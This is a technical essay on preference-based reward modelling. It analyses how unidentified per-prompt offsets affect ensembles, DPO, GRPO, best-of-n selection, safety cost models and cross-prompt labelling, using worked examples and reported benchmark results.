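Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the penalty to combine several reward models into an ensemble, not to make prompts comparable. If each model has its own offset for a prompt, the average of their scores still ranks the responses sensibly, because the average offset is the same for every response. If the ensemble uses the minimum or the median instead, the offsets can change the ranking.

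If one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 9 and 11, the minima are 1 and 0, so an ensemble that uses the minimum ranks the first response higher. Subtracting 20 from both of the second model's scores changes none of that model's predictions, but the minima become −11 and −9, and the ensemble now ranks the second response higher. Centring each model's scores gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −1 and 1 for the second, so the minima are −1 and −0.5. The ensemble then ranks the second response higher because the gap between the second model's scores is larger than the gap between the first model's.

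*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for choosing which responses to compare, includes a similar term for the same reason. The method measures uncertainty by how much several output layers disagree. Without a term that keeps each layer's scores near zero, the layers' scores could differ by arbitrary constants, and the measured uncertainty would partly reflect those constants.

### Reward models for individual users

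People disagree about what makes a good response, so some recent reward models give each user a separate reward function. *LoRe*, the low-rank method mentioned in the introduction, builds each user's reward from a few shared functions:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{r}u_{ik}\,f_k(x,y).$$

A network computes the shared functions $f_k$, and $u_{ik}$ is the weight that user $i$ places on $f_k$. For any fixed set of responses, the utilities form the low-rank matrix of Negahban and colleagues, but the network can also compute columns for new responses.

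The guarantees for matrices apply poorly to typical preference data. They assume that every user is equally likely to judge every available pair, but in most data sets each pair has one label from one annotator. With 1,000 users, 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and rank 3, the quantity that sets the scale of the error bound, $r\max\{d_1,d_2-G\}\log(2d)$, is about 299,000. That is about 30 labels per pair, before multiplying by the bound's large constant.

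Collecting more prompts would not help if each still had only one label. With a rank-3 matrix, each new prompt with two responses adds three unknown numbers, which describe the contrast between the responses, but only one label. The bound improves only when several users judge the same pair.

Features change this count too. If each shared function is linear in 4,096 known features, the 1,000 users and three functions have $3\times(1{,}000+4{,}096)-9=15{,}279$ free parameters, however many prompts there are. With 100,000 prompts and one label each, there are more than six labels per parameter. Separate weights for each user would require about 4.1 million parameters. Negahban and colleagues' theorem does not cover this version, because its comparisons involve individual items instead of feature vectors. Covering it would require a bound that combines low rank with an analysis like that of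 Zhu and colleagues. For a trained network, the bound would also have to allow the features to change.

The comparisons don't determine the offsets in either version, but low rank reduces their number for each prompt from one per user to $r$. Adding a constant $c_k(x)$ to each shared function changes user $i$'s scores for prompt $x$ by $\sum_k u_{ik}c_k(x)$ and leaves every within-prompt comparison unchanged. As with cars and phones, centring removes these constants, along with any difference in how much users value one prompt's responses over another's.

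A new user needs only $r$ weights, which a developer can estimate by logistic regression while holding the shared functions fixed. This takes at least $r$ comparisons whose gaps in the shared functions are linearly independent. It usually takes many more, because some weight estimates diverge to infinity when a single set of weights can explain every choice, as often happens with only a few comparisons. Every comparison can be between two responses to the same prompt, since the weights affect the reward gaps within a prompt. The fitted model can then rank responses to a new prompt for that user, as long as the shared functions capture what she cares about.

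## What reward scores can be used for when offsets are unknown

When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, and those comparisons link all of the prompt's responses, each prompt has one free offset. Whether the offsets matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. The developer can check by replacing every score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is any function of the prompt. If this changes the result of a procedure, the result depends on offsets that the comparisons did not determine.

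### Uses that the offset does not affect

In the simplest case, best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Adding the offset $C(x)$ to all $n$ scores does not change their order, so the developer keeps the same response.

Best-of-$n$ uses nothing but the order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues more broadly that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is right for best-of-$n$, but training a policy with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps. That training maximises

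$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this training. Adding $C(x)$ to the scores adds

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[C(x)\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big]=\mathbb E_x[C(x)],$$

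because the probabilities sum to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This is true even if the network cannot represent the ideal policy, since the ranking of all policies is unchanged.

The ideal policy has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

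Adding an offset $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator of the ideal policy and its normalizer $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\tau}$, so the factor cancels. If a prompt has two responses with scores 2 and 1, equal reference probabilities and $\tau=1$, the ideal policy picks the first with probability 0.731. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same policy. Doubling the original scores to 4 and 2 keeps the order but raises the probability to 0.881.

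The proof assumes that the policy does not influence which prompts it receives, but in a conversation each response affects what the user writes next. If a developer scores every turn separately and adds up the scores, the policy can raise its total by steering users towards prompts with high offsets, and the offsets then change which policy is best.

Offsets can also make training noisier. A basic policy-gradient method samples a response and moves the policy's parameters in proportion to the score times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Suppose the policy picks each of two responses half the time, and its parameter is the log-odds of the first. If the scores are 2 and 1, the two updates are 1 and −0.5. Adding an offset of 5 to both scores changes the updates to 3.5 and −3. The average update is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.75 to 3.25, so an equally precise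 estimate takes about 19 times as many samples. Subtracting the prompt's mean score first makes both updates 0.25.

Rafailov and colleagues also note that a normalising term that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimum, but omitting it can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. A second network that predicts the expected score for each prompt can replace the term, though they warn that this network can be hard to train.

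Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, avoids the second network. It samples several responses to each prompt and calls them a group, which has nothing to do with groups in the comparison graph. Each response's advantage, the number that replaces its score in the update, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores sampled for that prompt. An offset raises $r_i$ and $\bar r$ equally and leaves $s$ alone, so the advantages do not change.

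Dividing by $s$ also discards the size of the gap between scores, which the comparisons identify. Scores of 2 and 1 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do scores of 2 and 1.99. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so larger gaps still produce larger advantages.

### How DPO chooses an offset

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the closed form above and solves for the reward:

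$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two of them. Putting the rest into the usual reward-model loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The language model therefore doubles as a reward model, with the implicit score $\hat r(x,y)=\tau\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

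Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. This is the equivalence class of Negahban and colleagues in the case where each prompt is one group and everyone shares the same utilities. Centring picks the member of the class whose scores sum to zero for each prompt. DPO instead picks the member that satisfies

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}=1,$$

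which says only that the policy's probabilities sum to 1.

For the two responses with scores 2 and 1, equal reference probabilities and $\tau=1$, centring gives 0.5 and −0.5, while DPO's implicit scores are 0.38 and −0.62. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same implicit scores, so DPO does not recover the difference between the prompts either.

An implicit score of zero means only that training left the response's probability unchanged, so implicit scores are no more absolute than centred ones, even though they come from probabilities. Their average under the reference model is $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, which falls as the policy moves away from the reference. For a prompt whose two responses have scores 1 apart, that average is −0.12. For a prompt with a gap of 3, the implicit scores are 0.64 and −2.36, and the average is −0.86. The second average is lower because the gap is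 larger, which doesn't tell us whether the second prompt's responses are worse.

### Uses that depend on the offset

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to prompt A at 2 and 1, and two responses to prompt B at 7 and 6. Adding 5 to both of A's scores changes neither their order nor how well they fit the comparisons. The table shows how this shift affects several uses of the scores, assuming equal reference probabilities and $\tau=1$.

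| | A: 2, 1 and B: 7, 6 | A: 7, 6 and B: 7, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A | The first | The first |
| Chance that the ideal policy picks it | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A's scores minus A's mean | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Responses that score above 5 | B's two | All four |
| Average score for A and for B | 1.5 and 6.5 | 6.5 and 6.5 |
| A's scores after normalising over all four | −0.78, −1.18 | 1, −1 |

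A developer who filters training data with a threshold of 5 keeps only B's responses in the first case and everything in the second. Keeping the top half of all responses by score and blocking any response below a fixed score as a safety filter have the same flaw. Filters that only compare responses to the same prompt avoid it, such as keeping the best response to each prompt or dropping prompts whose best and worst responses score almost the same.

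Thresholds do make sense for reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these models have no free offset.

A developer can safely compare two policies' average scores if both answer the same prompts, because the offsets cancel from the difference. For example, if one policy gives the worse response to prompts A and B, it averages 3.5, and if another gives the better response to each, it averages 4.5. Adding 5 to A's scores raises the averages to 6 and 7, so the improvement is still 1. But if the first policy answers only A and the second only B, most of the apparent improvement comes from the offsets. This problem can easily arise when a company tracks the average score of its chatbot's live traffic, because users ask about different things from month to month.

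Normalising over a batch (subtracting the batch's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation) does not remove the offsets. In the first column of the table, it gives both of B's responses positive scores and both of A's negative ones. As before, the extra terms cancel on average but add noise.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can also change which policy is best, because that standard deviation includes the spread of the offsets. The gap of 1 between A's responses becomes 0.39 in the first column and 2 in the second. If the developer applies the KL penalty after normalising, with these scales held fixed, the best policy picks A's better response with probability 0.597 in the first column and 0.881 in the second. Clipping scores at a fixed maximum is even worse. A maximum of 5 would give B's two responses the same score but leave A's scores of 2 and 1 unchanged.

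Each reward model in an ensemble can have its own offset for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and median "meaningless" in that situation, and the example in the previous section supports this. They also tried the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses the members disagree about, but it has the same weakness because different offsets look like disagreement. For two models, it equals the minimum if one divides by 2 when computing the variance. The plain mean still ranks responses to one prompt correctly.

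In their experiments, taking the minimum performed worse than the other ways of combining scores. Free offsets probably do not explain this, because they trained the comparison-based models with their penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero.

### When one prompt has several groups

All the proofs so far assume that all of a prompt's responses share one offset. If the responses form several groups, each with its own offset, the offsets no longer cancel.

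Suppose the responses to prompt $x$ form groups $S_1,\dots,S_m$ with offsets $c_1,\dots,c_m$. For this prompt, changing the offsets adds

$$\sum_{k=1}^m c_k\,\pi(S_k\mid x)$$

to the training objective, where $\pi(S_k\mid x)$ is the total probability the policy gives to group $k$. This is the same for all policies only if the offsets are equal. The comparisons still determine how the ideal policy divides probability inside each group, but not how much each group receives.

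For example, let the first pair have utilities 1 and 0, and the second $1+t$ and $t$, with equal reference probabilities and $\tau=1$. The ideal policy gives the second pair a total probability of $\sigma(t)$, which is 0.5 at $t=0$ and 0.953 at $t=3$. The annotators' choices have the same probabilities for every $t$.

If the guess about $t$ is wrong, training on accurate comparisons can make the responses worse than no training. For example, if the true value is $t=-3$ but the reward model implies $t=3$, the trained policy has an average utility of −2.13. The untrained model, which picks all four responses equally often, has −1, and the best policy would reach 0.59.

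Best-of-$n$ and group-relative advantages fail in the same way. At $t=3$, the loser of the second pair outscores the winner of the first, and the mean of all four scores mixes the two offsets. Policy training is more sensitive to errors in the offset when $\tau$ is smaller. An error of 1 changes the odds between the two pairs by a factor of 2.7 at $\tau=1$ and about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$.

### Responses that nobody compared

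A response with no comparisons is a group of one. Language models can write far more responses than annotators will ever see, so if every response had its own free score, nearly all of them would be groups of one.

In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise DPO, arguing that its loss may have several minimisers, only one of which matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. They state in a proposition that the loss has no unique minimiser if some response is never sampled. They add that a disconnected comparison graph also produces several minimisers.

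Three responses are enough to see why. Let the reference model give each a probability of 1/3, let people prefer the first to the second 73.1% of the time, and suppose nobody compares the third with anything. With $\tau=1$, the policy

$$\big(0.731(1-q),\;\;0.269(1-q),\;\;q\big)$$

minimises DPO's loss for every $q$ between 0 and 1, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. The policy may almost never give the third response or almost always give it.

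The value of $q$ then depends on the training procedure. If each response has its own adjustable logit and all three start at zero, gradient descent ends with logits of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which gives $q=0.307$. The third logit stays at zero because the third response is never compared. This amounts to assuming, without evidence, that the unseen response is exactly as good as the average of the other two. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states more generally that when there are several minimisers, the result can depend on the optimiser and the starting point. It also shows that when each response has its own parameter, the matrix that governs identification is the graph Laplacian up to a constant. Its main analysis assumes that the minimiser is unique.

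The problem can be more extreme with real data, where each pair usually has a single label and its fitted gap can grow without limit. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, in this situation, DPO reaches its global minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has some. Most of the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

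*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a related example with three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. A policy can fit the rewards of the other two almost perfectly and still have a value of minus infinity, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives the third response a positive probability. DPO's loss never evaluates that penalty on the policy's own responses.

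Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty does evaluate it, and has a single optimal policy for any given reward function. But this does not solve the identification problem, because many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, and the policy is only as good as the reward function the developer happened to train.

### Does an energy-based model solve the problem?

Hong and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a model of the probability that a response is preferred to all others. They make this probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, normalized over all possible responses, and prove that maximum likelihood then has a unique solution up to the harmless constant for each prompt.

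The uniqueness comes from richer data and stronger assumptions. If we knew how often each response was the best of all possible responses, we could calculate the reward gaps from the ratios of those frequencies. Pairwise comparisons do not contain that information. Hong and colleagues also assume that people could only ever prefer a finite set of responses, and that every other response has a reward of minus infinity.

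Their practical method, energy preference alignment (EPA), approximates this model. It trains on each chosen response against the rejected one and also against responses taken from other prompts, on the assumption that an answer to a different question is worse. Each extra comparison still concerns a single prompt, so scores don't become comparable across prompts. A response that appears nowhere in the training data can also still take any probability without changing the loss, by the same argument as for DPO. The guarantee holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

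They tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using the UltraFeedback data set. The first column of numbers is the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the second is the MT-Bench score out of 10. "Margin" means adding a constant to the rejected response's score during training.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.16% | 6.44 |
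| DPO | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| DPO with margin | 22.33% | 7.67 |
| EPA with margin | 23.00% | 7.68 |

EPA did better than DPO on both benchmarks, but adding the margin to both methods reduced its lead from 1.8 points to 0.7 on AlpacaEval and from 0.16 to 0.01 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the margin improved DPO by more than switching to EPA did, even though the margin does not link responses that nobody compared. Hong and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its MT-Bench score, which somewhat inflates those scores. The results suggest that the extra contrasts help, but they do not show that having multiple minimisers limited DPO's performance.

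Their more direct evidence is that DPO did not give mismatched responses much lower implicit scores than rejected ones, although people would almost never prefer the mismatched ones. But this may be harmless. If the reference model gives a nonsensical answer a probability of $10^{-30}$, an implicit score of zero leaves that probability unchanged, and nobody will ever see the answer. The ambiguity matters most for responses that the model is likely to write but annotators did not compare. It also did not stop DPO from working in the original experiments, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

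There seems to be no published reply to Hong and colleagues, but later papers state conditions that rule the problem out. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assume that every response has a positive chance of being sampled, "to avoid degenerate identifiability issues". They draw both responses in a comparison independently, so every pair can occur. Under these assumptions, they prove that a related method, identity preference optimisation, has a unique solution, and they give an analogous result for DPO.

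This assumption is more plausible than it sounds, because a language model sampled without restrictions gives every text a positive probability. The premise of Hong and colleagues' proposition would therefore fail with unlimited comparisons of the model's own responses. But real data sets are finite, and common sampling settings give unlikely words zero probability.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) requires a connected comparison graph only to recover the full policy from the probability ratios of compared responses. A developer who only wants to rank the responses within each compared pair can drop that condition. Even when the graph is connected, errors can build up along long chains of comparisons.

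DPO can still fail when the comparisons cover every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in which the network cannot represent every policy. Whether DPO moves the policy in the right or the wrong direction there depends on how often annotators see each pair. The invariance proof for KL-regularised training still holds for such a network, but DPO no longer solves the same problem as that training.

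Neural networks score unseen responses by generalising from similar ones, so they can do better than the three-response example suggests. Best-of-$n$ depends entirely on this generalisation because the $n$ responses are usually new. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well it holds up during reinforcement learning on summaries. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five responses per prompt and compared how different reward models ranked them. The training reduced agreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. A shared offset cannot explain this disagreement, just as it could not explain why the models chose differently among 16 responses.

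## Connecting groups so that scores can be compared across them

A shop needs the offsets between groups to tell whether a customer would rather have a phone or a car, and a developer needs them to filter responses with one fixed score cutoff. More comparisons within the groups cannot determine these offsets, so finding them requires either another kind of data or an assumption about how the groups relate.

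The offset between two groups' scores can be learned from data only if changing it would change the probability of something people might be observed to do. If people sometimes choose between Phone Z and Car A, adding 1 to every phone's utility makes them choose the phone more often, so those choices identify the offset. Without such evidence, centring, a penalty on squared scores or a training run that starts at zero still produces an offset, but it would be the same whatever the true offset was.

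| Option | New data | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | Choices between items from different groups | People judge these pairs by the same utilities, and as reliably, as pairs within a group |
| Common reference item | Choices between the reference and an item from each group | The reference has the same utility wherever it appears |
| Ratings or a threshold | A label for a single item, such as "acceptable" | People apply the same standard in every group |
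| Shared features | None | The features that explain gaps within groups also explain differences between groups |
| Prior | None | The analyst's beliefs about the group averages are right |

Shared features and priors only select an offset between groups. Suppose an analyst's prior for the difference in average score between phones and cars is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A million comparisons within the groups would leave that standard deviation at 2, while 25 comparisons between a phone and a car with equal scores would reduce it to about 0.4.

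### What a link costs

A link is a pair of items from different groups that people compare. Each link merges at most two groups, so joining $G$ groups takes at least $G-1$ links. If each person has separate utilities, there are $G-1$ differences between groups to estimate for each person.

When the utilities within two groups are known, the only unknown is the difference between the groups' offsets. The earlier formula, $1/\sqrt{n\,\psi(x)}$, gives a standard error of 0.2 for this difference after 100 comparisons between equally valued items. If the items' utilities differ by 5, the standard error after 100 comparisons is 1.2. Even this understates the uncertainty, because there is a 51% chance that the worse item never wins, which would make the estimate infinite.

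The choice of link therefore matters a great deal. In the running example, all three of these links measure the same offset difference:

| Link | Utility gap | Chance that the phone wins | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone Z and Car A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.23 | 127 |
| Phone Y and Car B | 3 | 0.953 | 0.47 | 553 |
| Phone X and Car C | 5 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 3,760 |

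A small pilot can suggest that the worst phone and the best car make the best link, which the analyst would not know in advance. If a typical phone beats a typical car almost every time, the analyst can then try a worse phone or a better car. If even the worst phone is far better than the best car, the analyst needs items of intermediate value, such as motorbikes, to form a chain.

Errors in the utilities estimated within each group add to the error in the offset difference. If all six items were about equally good and the customer compared each pair within a group 100 times, using estimated utilities instead of known ones would raise the standard error of the offset difference from 0.2 to 0.24.

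With many groups, the layout of the links matters too. Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.2. If every group links to one central group, any two groups are at most two links apart, and the standard error of their offset difference is at most 0.28. In a chain of 101 groups, the standard error of the offset difference between the first and last groups is 2.

Collecting enough comparisons to link every group is hard for reward models, because each prompt is its own group. With 40,000 prompts, a developer needs 39,999 links, or about 4 million comparisons at 100 per link. If the developer instead assumes that all prompts on the same topic share an offset, 20 topics need only 19 links, or 1,900 comparisons. However, any real difference in offset between prompts on the same topic then becomes error in the scores.

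### A common reference item

A single reference item, such as a fixed sum of money, can serve as the central group. A shop could ask every customer to choose between a phone and the sum, and between a car and the same sum. This takes $G$ links instead of $G-1$, because the reference item is an extra group, but each new category needs only one new link. The sum should be worth about as much as some item in every category so that, like the central item of a star, it doesn't win or lose every time.

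The same response text under different prompts is not a valid reference for a reward model, because an item is a response together with its prompt. A developer might add the same refusal, such as "I can't help with that", to the responses for every prompt. That refusal may be the best response to a request for a poison recipe and the worst response to a trivia question. Treating the two refusals as one item would force their scores to be equal and distort the offsets of both prompts.

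A true common item would be a fixed prompt and response that annotators compare with responses to other prompts. Such comparisons are across prompts, so they raise the same doubts about whether people can make these judgements.

### Ratings and thresholds

People can also judge items one at a time. Suppose a person calls an item acceptable with probability $\sigma(\theta-\tau)$, where $\theta$ is its utility and $\tau$ is her threshold. If $\tau=2.5$ for every item, she calls the three cars acceptable with probabilities 0.378, 0.182 and 0.076, and the three phones with probabilities 0.924, 0.818 and 0.622. Her judgments show that she values the phones more.

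But she may have a different standard for each category. If her threshold is 1 for cars and 4 for phones, the acceptance probabilities are 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269 in both groups, so the labels recover only the centred utilities. In general, labels identify each group's offset only relative to that group's threshold. Star ratings have the same weakness, because four stars for a phone may not mean the same as four stars for a car.

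*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold to train a model of how harmful responses are. Annotators first label each response as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and as harmful otherwise. They then rank two responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

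If $y_1$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the loss for the cost model is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term does not depend on the prompt's offset, but the other two do. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. That response acts as a reference item shared by all prompts, so the labels connect the comparison graph. The shared list of 14 categories makes a common standard more plausible, though it does not guarantee that annotators draw the line at the same level of harm for every prompt.

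The labels may also determine the offset only roughly. Suppose two responses to a prompt have costs that differ by 1. If one is labelled harmful and the other safe, the best-fitting costs are 0.5 and −0.5. If both are labelled safe, the fit keeps improving as both costs fall, so no finite offset is best. The labels then determine only the sign of the costs. The size of the costs depends on what the network has learned from other prompts and how long training runs.

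Dai and colleagues use this zero when training the language model. They want to maximise the average helpfulness reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because that is hard to enforce, they add an adjustable constant to the average cost and limit the result instead. The cost model needs an anchor because its offsets change which policies meet the limit, whereas the helpfulness reward needs none because its offsets do not change which policy is best.

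Averaging creates another problem, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". If a response to one prompt has a cost of −6 and a response to another has a cost of 2, the average is −2, which satisfies the limit even though the second response is harmful. The amount of compensation depends on how far below zero the safe responses score, which the labels determine least well.

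Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the anchor itself. They argue that a prompt with $k$ responses has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, so the comparisons can push a response labelled safe above zero, and they report a counter-example with five responses.

Whether this happens depends on how often each label counts. Suppose five safe responses all start with a cost of zero. Each of the four comparisons involving the most harmful one raises its cost by 0.5 times the step size, and its safe label lowers the cost by the same amount each time it counts. If the label counts once, the cost initially rises. But the loss Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels with every pair, so this label counts four times and the increases and decreases cancel.

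For that loss, when each response has its own free score and the rankings never contradict the labels, one can prove the stronger result that the fit cannot settle with a safe response's cost above zero. If the highest cost among the safe responses were positive, each comparison in which that response is the more harmful one would push its cost up by at most 0.5, while the label that comes with the comparison would push it down by more than 0.5. Its other comparisons would also push it down.

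Real cost models share parameters across responses, so they can still make such mistakes. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which the Safe RLHF cost model scores a refusal as unsafe, although the refusal warns that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". They attribute this to sensitivity to keywords, which a correct zero point would not prevent. Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, and they report that it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. It also depends on one standard of harm for all prompts, and it does not use rankings, so it loses the information about which of two harmful responses is worse.

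### Using low rank to share links between people

If everyone has separate utilities, linking two groups seems to require cross-group comparisons from every person. A low-rank utility matrix can reduce this requirement. The derivation below is from the model and is not a theorem by Negahban and colleagues, but it uses their observation that the group averages lie in the column space of the utility matrix.

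Suppose the true matrix, including its offsets, has rank exactly $r$, so that $\Theta=UV^\top$, where $U$ has one row per person and $r$ columns. The offsets for group $k$ are everyone's average utilities for its items:

$$u_k=\frac{\Theta g_k}{n_k}=U\,\frac{V^\top g_k}{n_k}.$$

Every group's offsets are therefore a combination of the same $r$ columns of $U$. The columns of the centred matrix $\Theta_c=\Theta\Pi$ are combinations of them too. If $\Theta_c$ still has rank $r$, its columns span the same space as those of $U$. Comparisons within groups identify $\Theta_c$, so we can pick $r$ linearly independent columns of it and put them in a known matrix $A$. Then

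$$u_k=A\,b_k$$

for some vector $b_k$ of $r$ unknown numbers. Instead of one unknown per person, each group has $r$ in total.

For person $i$, the offsets of groups 1 and 2 differ by $a_i^\top(b_2-b_1)$, where $a_i^\top$ is her row of $A$. Cross-group comparisons by $r$ people with linearly independent rows are enough to find $b_2-b_1$, and hence the difference for everyone else. With 1,000 people and rank 3, comparisons by three such people could determine the difference for all 1,000, if each makes enough of them.

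For example, suppose a second person values every car and phone twice as much as the first person does. The matrix has rank 1 before and after centring. If the first person's links show that she values the average phone 3 units more than the average car, the second person's difference must be 6 units. An error of 0.2 in the first person's estimate becomes an error of 0.4 in the second person's.

The result fails if centring lowers the rank. In the earlier example of two people with the same centred utilities but opposite feelings about phones, the true matrix has rank 2 and the centred matrix has rank 1. Links from the first person give a difference of 3, and the rule would give the same difference to the second person, whose true difference is −2. Comparisons within groups cannot reveal this failure, so it is worth collecting links from more than $r$ people and checking whether the extra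 answers match the predictions.

### Accuracy of labels across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts might also improve a reward model's training data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that, under certain conditions, annotators pick the better response more often on average when the two responses answer different prompts. Typical response quality varies from prompt to prompt, so two randomly chosen responses tend to differ more in quality when their prompts differ, and people judge larger differences more accurately.

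The theorem assumes that the utilities of responses to each prompt have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. This distribution must have the same shape for every prompt, though its centre and spread may vary. The chance of a correct label must be the same function of the size of the utility gap for every pair, and must rise with the gap at a decreasing rate.

One step of the proof assumes that the difference of two utilities has the same distribution shape as each utility, which is true for normal distributions but not in general. If the spread is the same for every prompt, the conclusion still holds for any symmetric, single-peaked shape, because a difference in averages then only shifts the distribution of utility differences away from zero.

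Suppose the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\beta|x|)$ for a gap $x$, with $\beta=1$, and the utilities within each prompt are normal with variance 1. Annotators are then right about 72.5% of the time within a prompt. If the prompts' average utilities also vary with variance 1, annotators are right about 77.8% of the time across prompts. (The paper prints 67.5% for the first case, which is the value when the gap between two responses has variance 1 instead of 2.)

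More accurate labels can be less informative. In this example, the average curvature $\psi$ of a comparison falls from 0.182 within prompts to 0.151 across them, so each label provides about 17% less information about the size of its own gap. The paper also recommends comparing responses with similar rewards, based on its convergence theorem, which is a reason against comparing across prompts here. Cross-prompt comparisons can still be worthwhile because they provide the only direct information about offsets.

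The paper also tested the idea in simulations with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful data sets, which have about 42,000 training prompts each. In the main comparison, the reward models learned from 40,000 labels comparing either two responses to the same prompt or two prompt–response pairs drawn at random. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with $\beta=1$. To evaluate each trained reward model, the researchers used it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much this improved the simulated annotator's score.

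Cross-prompt labels did better on both data sets and with all three kinds of reward model tested. The paper shows the gains in charts but doesn't give the numbers.

A further experiment suggests that cross-prompt labels help most when the responses to each prompt have similar scores. The researchers generated ten responses per prompt and compared either the two with middling scores or the best and the worst. With the middling pairs, training on same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped substantially. With the extreme pairs, cross-prompt labels brought little benefit but did no obvious harm. Randomly drawn responses to one prompt were about as close in score as the middling pairs, so the result for middling pairs is more relevant to ordinary data collection.

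These experiments do not show that cross-prompt labels make scores comparable across prompts. Best-of-500 selection ranks responses to a single prompt, so offsets between prompts cannot affect it. The cross-prompt labels also came from annotators simulated with reward models. Most reward models learn from comparisons within prompts, and if these did too, their offsets were arbitrary and the labels partly reflected them.

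The cross-prompt labels also did not link all the responses. Linking 80,000 items, two responses to each of 40,000 prompts, takes at least 79,999 comparisons, twice as many as the experiment used. Any connection between the groups that remained separate came from features the network shares across prompts.

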